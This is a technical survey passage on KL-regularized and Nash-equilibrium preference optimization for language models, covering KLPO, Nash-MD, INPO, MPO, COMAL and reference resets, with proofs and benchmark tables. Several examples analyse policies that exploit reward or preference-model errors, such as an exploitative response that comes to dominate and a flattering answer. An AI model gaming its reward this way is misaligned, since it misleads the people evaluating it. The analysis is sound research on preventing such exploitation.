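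Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, builds the whole objective around the policy that generated the data. In KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO), that policy, μ, is also the reference for the KL penalty. Zhang identifies the exact solution as one step of mirror descent with KL:

β · log( π(y)/μ(y) ) = f(y) − c

where f is a reward or advantage and c is a normalizing constant. KLPO fits this equation by least squares to the responses that μ produced. PPO multiplies its updates by the ratio π/μ, which can become extreme when the data are old, and so has to clip it. In KLPO the ratio appears only inside a logarithm and needs no clipping. The main version works token by token and needs just one response per prompt. Zhang proves that its gradient estimates are correct on average, but leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

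KLPO needs no separate reference model, so its objective contains no term for the original checkpoint. Using older data slows the drift from that checkpoint but does not prevent it. Suppose the reward is fixed and each update exactly solves the response-level version of the objective, centred on a policy m updates older than the current one. The total tilt then grows by r/β every m + 1 updates rather than at every update. Keeping the policy near the checkpoint requires a separate pull towards a fixed policy, as in Nash-MD.

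## Keeping a fixed target while the centre of each step moves

A single update can penalize divergence from two policies at once. A penalty towards the latest policy limits how far the update moves, and a penalty towards a fixed policy limits how far training can move in total. The latest policy is then the proximal centre, and the fixed policy, written μ here, is the regularization target. In practice μ is usually the original checkpoint. The update is

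π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximizes E_π[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) − (1/η − τ) · KL(π ‖ π_t)

where τ sets the pull towards μ and η is the step size. The penalties have a total weight of 1/η, which corresponds to β in a refreshed round. At τ = 0 the target disappears and the update is one refreshed round. At τ = 1/η the latest policy disappears and the update is ordinary training against a fixed reference.

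### Where the updates settle

Apart from a constant, the two penalties equal a single penalty of weight 1/η towards a mixture proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ). The exact solution is therefore an exponential tilt of that mixture:

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · r(y) + constant

The partly refreshed reference that Chen and colleagues studied in iterative IPO has the same form, with α = 1 − ητ.

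Suppose the reward never changes and training starts at μ. Let d_t(y) = log π_t(y) − log μ(y) be the tilt away from μ. Subtracting log μ(y) from both sides gives, up to a constant,

d_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) · d_t(y) + η · r(y)

The tilt is ηr after one update, ηr + (1 − ητ)ηr after two, and so on. Summing this geometric series gives

log π_t(y) = log μ(y) + (r(y)/τ) · (1 − (1 − ητ)^t) + constant

When 0 < ητ ≤ 1, the power shrinks to zero as t grows, and the policy settles at log μ(y) + r(y)/τ, the optimum of one round against μ with penalty strength τ. The step size η affects only how fast the policy gets there. As τ approaches 0, the formula becomes log μ(y) + ηt · r(y), which is the k-round formula with η = 1/β, and the tilt grows without limit as t increases.

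The earlier example had an ordinary, a good and an exploitative response, with starting probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With η = 1, the exploitative response's probability changes as follows.

| Updates | No target (τ = 0) | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 12% | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 59% | 35% | 8% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 87% | 12% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 12% |

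At τ = 1/3, training settles at the policy that refreshed training reaches after three rounds, which was the best point to stop. At τ = 0.1, it settles at the policy refreshed training reaches after ten rounds, when the exploit dominates. Using a fixed target means choosing τ instead of when to stop, and the proxy reward can't guide either choice.

The fixed target does help when developers later correct mistakes in the scores, because every update multiplies the effect of the old scores by 1 − ητ. At η = 1 and τ = 1/3, less than 2% of that effect remains after ten updates. Errors in solving each round fade in the same way. If each round adds an error of at most e to a log-probability, the accumulated error never exceeds e/(ητ). This limit is large when steps are short and the pull toward the target is weak. At η = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, it is 1,000e.

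### Why the centre still moves

Exact updates end at the same policy as training directly against μ, so moving the centre affects only the path training takes. Huang and colleagues use one problem to show how a fixed reference can stall learning. In that problem, the base model needs at most about six attempts on average to produce a best response. Yet policy-gradient training with a KL penalty towards the base model makes the best responses exponentially rare before it recovers, even with exact gradients and a steadily rising reward. This happens at every penalty strength that allows a near-optimal policy, because such a penalty must be weak, and a weak penalty strongly counters the fall in the best responses' probability only after most of that fall has happened.

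With two KL terms, the total penalty on each step stays at 1/η however small τ is, so a developer can keep steps short without forcing the final policy to stay close to μ. The guarantee Huang and colleagues prove for resets covers only τ = 0. But the formula above shows that, for any τ, the highest-reward response never becomes less likely than it was under μ if the reward is constant and the updates are exact.

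### Preferences as a game

A reward puts all responses on one scale, but a group's preferences may not fit on one. Suppose three equally large groups of readers compare a brief, a detailed and a humorous answer. The first group ranks them humorous, brief, detailed; the second detailed, humorous, brief; and the third brief, detailed, humorous. Each reader is consistent, but two-thirds of readers prefer brief to detailed, two-thirds detailed to humorous, and two-thirds humorous to brief. These majority preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce.

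Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) use such a cycle in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* to argue for training without a reward. They fit a preference model P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, and write P(π ≻ π′) for its average over responses from policies π and π′. Alignment then becomes a game in which one player chooses π and receives P(π ≻ π′), while the opponent chooses π′ and receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′).

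In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Because the game treats both players alike, they can use the same equilibrium policy, which wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the cycle above, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that favoured brief answers would lose to one that favoured humorous answers.

To keep the solution near μ, Munos and colleagues penalize both players for diverging from it:

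P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ μ)

This regularized game has exactly one equilibrium, π*_τ. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, characterize it by an equation that amounts to

log π*_τ(y) = log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π*_τ)/τ + constant

This has the same form as the earlier limit, log μ + r/τ, but with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy. Suppose μ gives the brief answer 60% of the time, the detailed one 30% and the humorous one 10%. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium shares are about 60%, 17% and 22%. The humorous answer's share rises because it beats the brief answer, which is the most common, while the detailed answer's share falls because it loses to the brief one. At τ = 0.01, the shares are 36%, 30% and 34%, close to the unregularized equilibrium.

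The equilibrium policy can't be far from μ on average. It does not lose the regularized game to μ, so P(π*_τ ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π*_τ ‖ μ) is at least 1/2. A win rate is at most 1, so the divergence is at most 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at τ = 0.1.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than reward maximization does. When the population's preferences form a nearly balanced cycle, a small change in the size of one group can switch reward maximization from always giving one answer to always giving another, while each answer's share in the equilibrium barely changes. A KL penalty would also make that switch more gradual, because the competing rewards would be almost equal.

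Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that if the advantage of one response over another is the difference between their scores, the regularized equilibrium is the usual exponential tilt of μ by those scores, so the game doesn't change the solution. They also object that guarding against the worst possible opponent, as an equilibrium does, may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model.

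### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, applies mirror descent to this game. At each update it forms the mixture that appeared in the two-KL solution:

π_t^μ(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)

This is a geometric mixture, because it averages log-probabilities. With ητ = 0.1, each log-probability is 90% from the latest policy and 10% from μ, before normalization. Nash-MD uses the mixture both as the centre of the step and as the opponent:

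π_{t+1} = the policy π that maximizes η · P(π ≻ π_t^μ) − KL(π ‖ π_t^μ)

The exact solution is

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) · log π_t(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ π_t^μ) + constant

which is the two-KL update with a win rate in place of the reward. The win rate changes as the policy changes, so the geometric series no longer proves convergence. Munos and colleagues prove it another way. If the step size at update t is 2/(τ(t + 2)), then after T updates

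KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1))

The guarantee applies to the last policy, whereas many algorithms for games guarantee only that the average of all their policies approaches an equilibrium. Using that average would mean storing every past model. At τ = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.1 nats after about 8,000 updates.

The proof tracks the distance from the equilibrium through one update. Mixing in μ gives

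KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t^μ) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + ητ · [ KL(π*_τ ‖ μ) − KL(π_t^μ ‖ μ) ]

The mirror-descent step from the mixture then gives

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t^μ) + η · [ 1/2 − P(π*_τ ≻ π_t^μ) ] + 2η²

The 1/2 is the mixture's win rate against itself, and 2η² allows for the length of the step. When the inequalities are combined, the win rate and the KL terms involving μ add up to η · [1/2 − P_τ(π*_τ ≻ π_t^μ)]. This can't be positive, because the equilibrium policy never loses the regularized game. The terms fit together because the opponent is the mixture, whose own divergence from μ appears in the mixing inequality. What remains is

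KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η²

Each update removes a fraction ητ of the distance and adds at most 2η². With a constant step size, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. The theorem uses shrinking step sizes, which bring the bound to zero.

The theorem assumes a table that stores a separate probability for every response, exact win rates, and exactly solved updates, none of which a language model has. Normalizing the mixture would require a sum over all possible texts, so the neural-network version mixes the two models' next-token probabilities one token at a time. This gives a different distribution over whole responses from the theorem's mixture, and Munos and colleagues do not analyse the difference.

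The neural-network version also takes one gradient step per update instead of solving the update's optimization problem. The penalty towards the latest policy then has no effect, as with a reference refreshed after every step, so only the learning rate keeps each step short. The penalty towards μ remains. Developers can also set the share of μ in the opponent separately from τ.

### The same update under three names

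Online mirror descent on the regularized game differs from Nash-MD only in measuring win rates against the latest policy instead of the mixture. Magnetic mirror descent also has one KL term towards the latest policy and one towards a fixed policy, the "magnet". *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduced it and tested it on games such as poker and a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapts online mirror descent to language models.

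| Method | Centre | Target | Opponent | Guarantee for exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | Latest policy | μ | Latest policy | The average of all policies converges (standard analysis) |
| Magnetic mirror descent | Latest policy | Magnet | Latest policy | The last policy converges exponentially if η ≤ τ/L² |
| INPO | Latest policy | Original checkpoint | Latest policy | KL of the last policy ≤ 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), if log-ratios are bounded |
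| Nash-MD | Mixture of latest policy and μ | μ | The same mixture | KL of the last policy ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)) |

The methods in the first three rows are the same algorithm when solved exactly. Magnetic mirror descent gives the latest policy a weight of 1/η instead of 1/η − τ, which Sokota and colleagues show is equivalent to changing the step size. With a constant reward, its tilt is (r/τ) · (1 − (1 + ητ)^(−t)), which converges to r/τ as before.

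Their exponential guarantee therefore covers all three methods when steps are short enough, so the last policy can converge without playing against the mixture. L is the largest payoff in the game, which is at most 1 for preferences. At τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, each update divides the bound on the KL divergence by 1.01. A policy that starts at μ, at most 5 nats from the equilibrium, is guaranteed to be within 0.1 nats of it after about 400 updates, compared with 8,000 under the Nash-MD theorem.

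INPO's bound assumes that |log(π_t(y)/μ(y))| is at most some number B, and C is the larger of Bτ and 1. Zhou and colleagues object that nobody has verified this assumption. For exact updates that start at μ, it follows from the update rule. Each update averages the old tilt with P(y ≻ π_t)/τ, which lies between 0 and 1/τ, so B is at most 1/τ and C is 1. The objection still holds for neural networks, whose updates are inexact. Zhou and colleagues propose EGPO, which aims for the same equilibrium. It takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and uses them for the real step. They prove that the last policy converges exponentially. Random noise in the win rates leaves a constant error but does not slow the convergence.

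### INPO in practice

INPO needs no samples from a mixture. In the notation used here, it minimizes

E[ ( log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_t^μ(y_w)/π_t^μ(y_l)) − η/2 )² ]

over pairs of responses from the latest policy. This is the IPO loss with β = 1/η and the geometric mixture as its reference. The mixture's normalizing constant cancels in the ratio, so the loss requires only the probabilities that π_t and μ assign to the two responses.

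Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model for three rounds, with new prompts in each. A preference model chose the best and worst of eight responses. INPO won 42.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and 37.8% on Arena-Hard, against 28.5% and 29.6% for iterative DPO. When the team removed the fixed target by setting τ to 0, INPO still scored 41.6% and 36.5%, so the target accounts for about one point of INPO's lead on each benchmark.

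Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, found a larger benefit from adding a penalty towards μ to SPPO, a self-play method with no fixed target. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 28.5% to 35.4% for Mistral-7B and from 38.8% to 43.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 50.5% to 51.8% for a Gemma model. The penalty for Mistral used KL divergence in both directions, so that result does not test the usual penalty alone. Tang and colleagues point out that SPPO relies on a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, which may judge badly once the policy has moved away from μ.

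Limited data cause a different problem, which the convergence theorems avoid by assuming that every win rate is known. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) constructed a game in which INPO, with high probability, makes no useful progress until it has sampled a number of pairs proportional to e^(1/(4τ)). At τ = 0.01, that exponential is about 72 billion. Because INPO learns only from responses that its own policy produces, it can miss rare responses that would reveal a weakness. To address this, they add a policy that searches for opponents the current policy has not learned to handle.

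### Nash-MD on summaries

Munos and colleagues tested the neural-network version of Nash-MD on Reddit summaries. They started from a fine-tuned T5X model, which also served as μ, and trained for 10,000 steps at τ = 0.008 with a 3-billion-parameter preference model. The runs differed in the weight of μ in the opponent. At a weight of 0 the policy plays against itself, and at 1 it trains only against μ, learning a best response to it. They used a larger model, PaLM 2, to compare the results. The table gives each trained policy's win rate in per cent, with a margin of error of up to 2.3 points.

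| Weight of μ in opponent | Against μ | Against RLHF | Against self-play | Against best response to μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3 | 48.9 | — | 78.9 |
| 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 83.7 |
| 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 80.4 |
| 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 81.3 |
| 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 79.0 |
| 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 | 65.8 |
| 1 (best response) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 | — |

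The mixtures with weights of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375 beat both self-play and the best response to μ, although the 50.4% win rate at 0.25 is within the margin of error. The dip between 0.125 and 0.375 is larger than that margin, so differences between training runs probably also matter. The policy trained only to beat μ did worst, even against μ. Munos and colleagues suggest that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors about that one opponent.

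They also tried opponents built by averaging past parameters, much as a soft update does. The latest policies from those runs won 46.8% and 32.0% of comparisons with the RLHF model. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because the RLHF model learned from a separate reward model with its own penalty strength.

Every run had the same penalty towards μ, so the experiment shows the effect of changing the opponent but does not show the effect of removing the target. The penalty was also weak, since at τ = 0.008 the equilibrium could be as far as 62.5 nats from μ. Even if all 10,000 steps had been exact updates with the theorem's step sizes, the theorem would guarantee only that the policy was within 12.5 nats of that equilibrium.

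### What the target limits

If training starts at μ and every update is exact, the pull toward μ prevents any response from becoming more than e^(1/τ) times as probable as it was under μ, however many updates follow, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. This limit is about 2.7 at τ = 1, 22,000 at τ = 0.1, and 10^54 at τ = 0.008, where it rules out almost nothing. A fixed target meaningfully restricts the policy only if τ is large enough, and published experiments choose τ mainly for performance.

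A fixed target can't make up for a bad preference model. In the earlier antivirus example, refreshed rounds raise the share of harmful suggestions from 1% towards 100%. With a fixed target at τ = 0.2, the share still rises to 60% before stopping.

The target can be bad even when the reward model is right. Suppose the reward model correctly scores the safe suggestion 1 and the harmful one 0, but μ produces each half the time. At τ = 1, the trained policy still makes the harmful suggestion in 27% of its answers, however long training lasts. Lowering τ to 0.2 cuts this to 0.7%, but it would also let a mistaken reward model move the policy further from μ. Choosing τ therefore means judging whether μ or the preference model is more reliable, and the convergence theorems take both as given.

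## Moving the target in stages towards the unregularized equilibrium

With a fixed target μ, training converges to π*_τ, the equilibrium of the regularized game. Some methods use two loops to seek an equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. The inner loop solves the game regularized towards μ, and the outer loop replaces μ with the solution and starts the next stage, usually with the same τ. The target is fixed within each stage, but after the first stage nothing keeps it close to the original checkpoint.

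### Why a fixed target stops short

Recall that the regularized equilibrium satisfies

log π*_τ(y) = log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π*_τ)/τ + constant

If this policy were also an equilibrium of the original game, no response could win more than half its comparisons against it. The policy's own responses win half on average, so each of them must win exactly half. The middle term would then be the same for every response, which leaves π*_τ = μ. A fixed target therefore leads to an equilibrium of the original game only if μ already is one.

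Lowering τ reduces the error. In the regularized game no policy beats π*_τ, so a response y can win at most 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y)) of its comparisons with π*_τ. At τ = 0.01, a response with probability 0.001 under μ can win at most 57%.

But a smaller τ also slows the inner loop. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) proves that each mirror-descent update multiplies the KL divergence from the solution by at most 1 − ητ/2, if the step size η is at most τ/(τ² + 1/2). At the largest permitted step, each update is guaranteed to reduce the divergence by a fraction of about τ². At that rate, halving the divergence takes about 70 updates at τ = 0.1 and 6,900 at τ = 0.01. Moving the target lets τ stay large enough to solve each game in a manageable number of updates.

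### Origins in poker-like games

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) developed the two-loop method for games such as poker, in which players can't see everything. It studies players who favour the actions that have earned the most so far, with a penalty that keeps their choices spread out. If the equilibrium mixes all the actions, play keeps returning close to where it began and never settles.

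Penalizing both players for KL divergence from a fixed policy makes play converge but shifts the equilibrium. Regularized Nash dynamics removes this shift by solving a sequence of games, each regularized towards the solution of the one before. A later version of the method learned to play the board game Stratego. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) chose the method to train game-playing agents partly for its convergence guarantee. They note that magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet produces a policy that a strong opponent can still exploit.

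The sequence for poker-like games starts from a uniformly random policy, which nobody wants to preserve, but in language-model training it starts from a fine-tuned checkpoint that developers may have good reason to stay near.

### The proximal-point argument

Let π_t be the target in stage t and π_{t+1} the solution of that stage's game. Because π_{t+1} is an equilibrium of that game, it maximizes

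P(π ≻ π_{t+1}) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the usual penalized objective, with the win rate against π_{t+1} as the reward. The three-point identity for mirror descent therefore applies. For any policy p,

P(p ≻ π_{t+1}) − 1/2 = τ · [ KL(p ‖ π_t) − KL(p ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) ]

Now let p be π*, an equilibrium of the original game. It wins at least half its comparisons against every policy, so the left side can't be negative, and

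KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_t) − KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)

Every stage that changes the policy brings it closer to π*. The distance can't fall below zero, so the changes must shrink to nothing.

Any limit π̂ of the sequence is then the solution of the game regularized towards π̂ itself. Putting π̂ on both sides of the equilibrium equation cancels log π̂(y), so P(y ≻ π̂) is the same for every response y. These win rates average one half under π̂, so each is one half. No response beats π̂, so π̂ is an equilibrium of the original game. The distance to π̂ also falls at every stage, so the whole sequence converges to it.

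The argument works for any positive τ. A smaller τ allows larger moves between stages but makes each stage harder to solve.

### A cycle whose solution is a mixture

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three responses with cyclic preferences among them. B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. In the only equilibrium, A and C each have probability 4/11 and B has probability 3/11.

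The table shows exact calculations for this game from the team's starting point of 20%, 50% and 30%. It contrasts the staged method at τ = 0.1 with iterative IPO at β = 0.1, which refreshes its reference every round and compares responses from the latest policy.

| Stages or rounds | Staged targets: A / B / C | Iterative IPO: A / B / C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% / 50% / 30% | 20% / 50% / 30% |
| 1 | 27% / 28% / 45% | 4% / 21% / 75% |
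| 2 | 36% / 24% / 40% | 10% / 1% / 89% |
| 3 | 38% / 26% / 36% | 68% / under 0.1% / 32% |
| 4 | 37% / 27% / 36% | 98% / under 0.1% / 2% |
| Equilibrium | 36% / 27% / 36% | 36% / 27% / 36% |

Both methods multiply each response's old probability by exp(10 × its win rate) and renormalize. Iterative IPO measures the win rate against the old policy, while a stage measures it against the new one. C wins 64% of comparisons with the starting policy, so iterative IPO raises its share to 75%, even though A becomes the better response once C is that common. The staged solution accounts for this change, but each stage requires many inner updates and so takes much more computation than an exact IPO round in this small game.

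If the target were fixed, the policy would stay at the first stage's solution, where always answering C wins 53% of comparisons. Later stages remove that advantage. Near the equilibrium, each stage reduces the remaining KL divergence by about 81% at τ = 0.1, compared with 4% at τ = 1.

A model can therefore lose the original reference and still give more than one response. But this mixture of responses comes from the cycle in the preferences, not from the checkpoint. If one response beat every other, the only equilibrium would be always to give that response, and staged training would approach it just as refreshed training approaches the highest scalar reward.

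### What the proofs assume

Liu and colleagues assume that some equilibrium of the original game gives a positive probability to every response the fine-tuned model can produce. This is a very strong assumption for language models, although the paper calls it mild and it holds in the three-response cycle. Every response in an equilibrium policy must win exactly half its comparisons against that policy. A language model gives almost any string some probability, so gibberish would have to win half its comparisons too. The assumption also rules out every game with a single overall winner.

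Without the assumption, the three-point identity still gives a weaker guarantee. Summing it over T stages shows that a response's win rate, averaged over the stages' solutions, is at most 1/2 + τ log(1/π₀(y))/T. For a response with an initial probability of one in a billion, the excess over one half is at most about 0.02 after 100 stages at τ = 0.1. This bound applies to the average of all the policies, but these methods are meant to use only the last one.

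The main theorem also assumes an exact solution at every stage. A second theorem allows errors that shrink as 1/t⁴, but the first stage's error must be extremely small, at most about 10⁻²⁴ nats in the three-response game. Exact mirror descent could reach that accuracy in about 5,300 updates at τ = 0.1, but a neural network trained on sampled comparisons could not.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves convergence for a similar sequence of games, using magnetic mirror descent as the inner loop. The proof uses a KL divergence in the opposite direction from the penalty in the paper's game, but the argument above gives the same decrease for the penalty as written. The paper also states a result for replacing the target after a fixed number of updates, but the proof of that result lets the number go to infinity.

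### Magnetic Preference Optimization in practice

To save memory, Wang and colleagues' practical version of MPO uses one frozen model as both the reference and the opponent, and replaces it with the current policy at intervals. This changes the inner problem, because between replacements the policy learns to beat that frozen opponent while staying near it. Solving this problem exactly gives the iterative IPO update in the table, with win rates measured against the old policy. In the three-response cycle, this update would spiral away from the equilibrium, though more slowly at the penalty strengths of 0.2 and 0.3 used in the experiments. The convergence theorem therefore does not explain the experimental results.

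The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts from two safety datasets, split across three rounds. A separate cost model, not used in training, scored the answers, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 6.37 | 11.33 |
| MPO, round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 |
| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 |
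| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 |

When GPT-4o compared the third-round model with the fine-tuned one, it preferred the third-round model in 79.5% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 9.6%. The model trained without self-play won only 30.1%. The team concluded that a policy can overfit to its opponent, much as it can overfit to a reward model. Keeping only the reference fixed also gave worse results than updating it.

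General ability improved only slightly. Over four rounds, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, while its score on one of them, MUSR, fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

Moving the KL penalty from the loss into the reward is equivalent in theory, but in practice the version that did this reached only −4.81 on PKU-SafeRLHF after three rounds. It also used a penalty strength of 0.02 instead of 0.2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the penalty.

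### COMAL's single change of target

COMAL's inner loop is INPO, which keeps its target fixed. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes through the prompts. They replaced the target once, after two passes, when INPO had stopped improving. COMAL then kept improving until the sixth pass, while INPO began to decline after the fifth.

COMAL's best checkpoint beat iterative IPO's best in 55.9% of comparisons and INPO's best in 51.3%. The 51.3% is 413 wins on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a lead that chance could easily produce. COMAL won 55.2% of comparisons against a version of INPO with stronger regularization.

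When the team replaced the target, they also increased the overall penalty strength fivefold to stabilize training, so the later improvement may come from either change. The settings were also far outside the range covered by the convergence theorem. INPO began with τ ≈ 0.0007 and η = 500, whereas the theorem allows a step size of at most about 0.0013 at that τ.

### Proximal Point Nash Learning keeps the original target

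*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) also uses an outer and an inner loop, but to reach the regularized equilibrium π*_τ, as in Nash-MD. Each inner game has one penalty, of strength τ, for deviating from the fixed reference and another, of strength λ, for deviating from the previous game's solution. The outer loop moves only the centre of the second penalty, so the limit is still regularized towards the fixed reference.

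The second penalty makes training more stable. The team analysed parameterized policies, for which even exact gradient steps can face a difficult, non-convex problem. Their proof for simple self-play requires τ to be large enough, but the two-loop version works for smaller τ because λ adds to the regularization of each inner game. The proof still requires a well-behaved parameterization, which the team verified for tables of probabilities and certain other models but not for large language models.

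If the inner loop is exact, each outer step divides the bound on KL(π*_τ ‖ π_k) by 1 + τ/(2λ). At λ = 10τ, halving the bound takes about 14 outer steps. As τ approaches zero with λ fixed, the divisor approaches 1 and the guaranteed rate disappears. The inner game then becomes the same as COMAL's, so the pull towards a fixed policy also gives this method its exponential rate.

In practice, Nash Prox moves the second centre gradually with a soft update. On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a larger Gemma model as judge, it won 53.4% of comparisons with online DPO and 56.3% with online IPO, each plus or minus 1.7 points. Online IPO also has a fixed reference, so the comparison with it supports adding a moving centre while keeping the original target. The team left out Nash-MD because sampling from its mixture was too slow.

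### Whether the pull towards μ is a bias or a safeguard

Wang and colleagues object that the regularized equilibrium fails to reflect "true human preferences". Liu and colleagues want a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy, a property they call robust alignment. The penalty towards a fixed μ removes that guarantee. Munos and colleagues value the penalty because it keeps the policy near the preference model's data and near a policy known to be safe.

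Both sides accept the same mathematics. Suppose the three-response cycle gains a flattering answer, D, that beats each of the others 60% of the time under the preference model. The checkpoint gives D 0.1% of the time and otherwise follows the 4:3:4 mixture. At τ = 0.1, each stage multiplies the odds of D by e. With a fixed target, D's share stops at 0.3%. With staged targets, it passes 50% after seven stages and reaches 96% after ten.

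If people actually prefer D 60% of the time, the fixed target suppresses a better answer. If they would reject D nine times out of ten, and the preference model overestimates its appeal because the training data contained few such answers, staged training ends with a policy that people almost always reject. The theorem holds in both cases because it guarantees a win rate of at least half under the preference model's predictions, not under people's actual preferences.

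Preference models may stay reliable further from their data than reward models do. Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores depend on which policy supplied the comparisons, even with unlimited data, because each score summarizes how a response fares against the others in the dataset. A preference model takes both responses as input, so it can learn each comparison directly. This advantage doesn't help with kinds of response that the data barely cover.

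The experiments give limited evidence about whether the preference models stayed accurate as the target moved. Liu and colleagues evaluated their policies with the same preference model that supplied the training labels, so their win rates can't reveal its errors. Wang and colleagues measured improvement over three rounds with both a separate cost model and GPT-4o, which suggests that the preference model remained useful for judging safety during those rounds. Neither team collected new human comparisons as training moved the policy away from the checkpoint.

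## Experiments comparing refreshed and fixed references

Ackermann and colleagues found in real training runs that keeping the original checkpoint as the reference and lowering the penalty strength β was not a substitute for refreshing the reference. The two approaches would be equivalent under exact training with a constant reward, where k refreshed rounds at β give the same policy as one round at β/k.

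### Resets in reinforcement learning

The team trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries from the fine-tuned checkpoint. The team fitted a proxy reward model to those labels and trained policies against the proxy. The gold model then compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset.

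The reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt (here, eight) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. One version kept a KL penalty towards the original checkpoint. The other replaced the reference with the current policy, usually every 200 gradient steps. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

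| Model | Fine-tuned checkpoint | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added about 16 points for the two smallest models and 8 for the larger Pythia model, but nothing for the larger Qwen model. Refreshing the reference in DPO changed the result by less than 2 points in either direction, a much weaker effect than the TR-DPO paper reported. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model scored higher than the 2.8-billion one, so tuning or chance probably accounts for a few points in this table.

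### Lowering β instead

The team tried six constant values of β with a fixed reference on the smaller Pythia model. In a plot of gold score against KL divergence from the original checkpoint, none of the six runs matched the results with resets.

They also tried a schedule that kept the original checkpoint as the reference but reduced the penalty to β/i in round i. If training solved every round exactly, each round would end with the same policy under this schedule as under resets. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

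The mismatch described earlier came from comparing a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06 with a reset run at β = 0.3. The two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the reset run had a much higher gold reward. Their policies therefore differed, and at least one must have been far from its exact solution.

These controls rule out the simplest explanation, that the penalty had grown large enough to outweigh the reward and resets helped only by removing it. The stalled learning that Huang and colleagues analysed is also an unlikely cause, because it would have held down the proxy reward too.

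The runs with resets also used a β about five times larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resets. They strongly penalized divergence from a recent copy of the policy, while the fixed-reference runs weakly penalized divergence from the original. The results therefore may not apply to resets without a larger β. Seven rounds at β = 0.06, each optimized exactly, are equivalent to one round at β below 0.009, which is far lower than any value the team tried with a fixed reference.

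The benefits of resets also take longer to appear. When the team varied the interval between resets, longer intervals generally gave a higher gold reward at the same KL divergence, but intervals of 400 steps were too resource-intensive to be practical. TR-DPO showed the opposite pattern on Llama-3, where shortening the interval to 32 steps raised the benchmark score.

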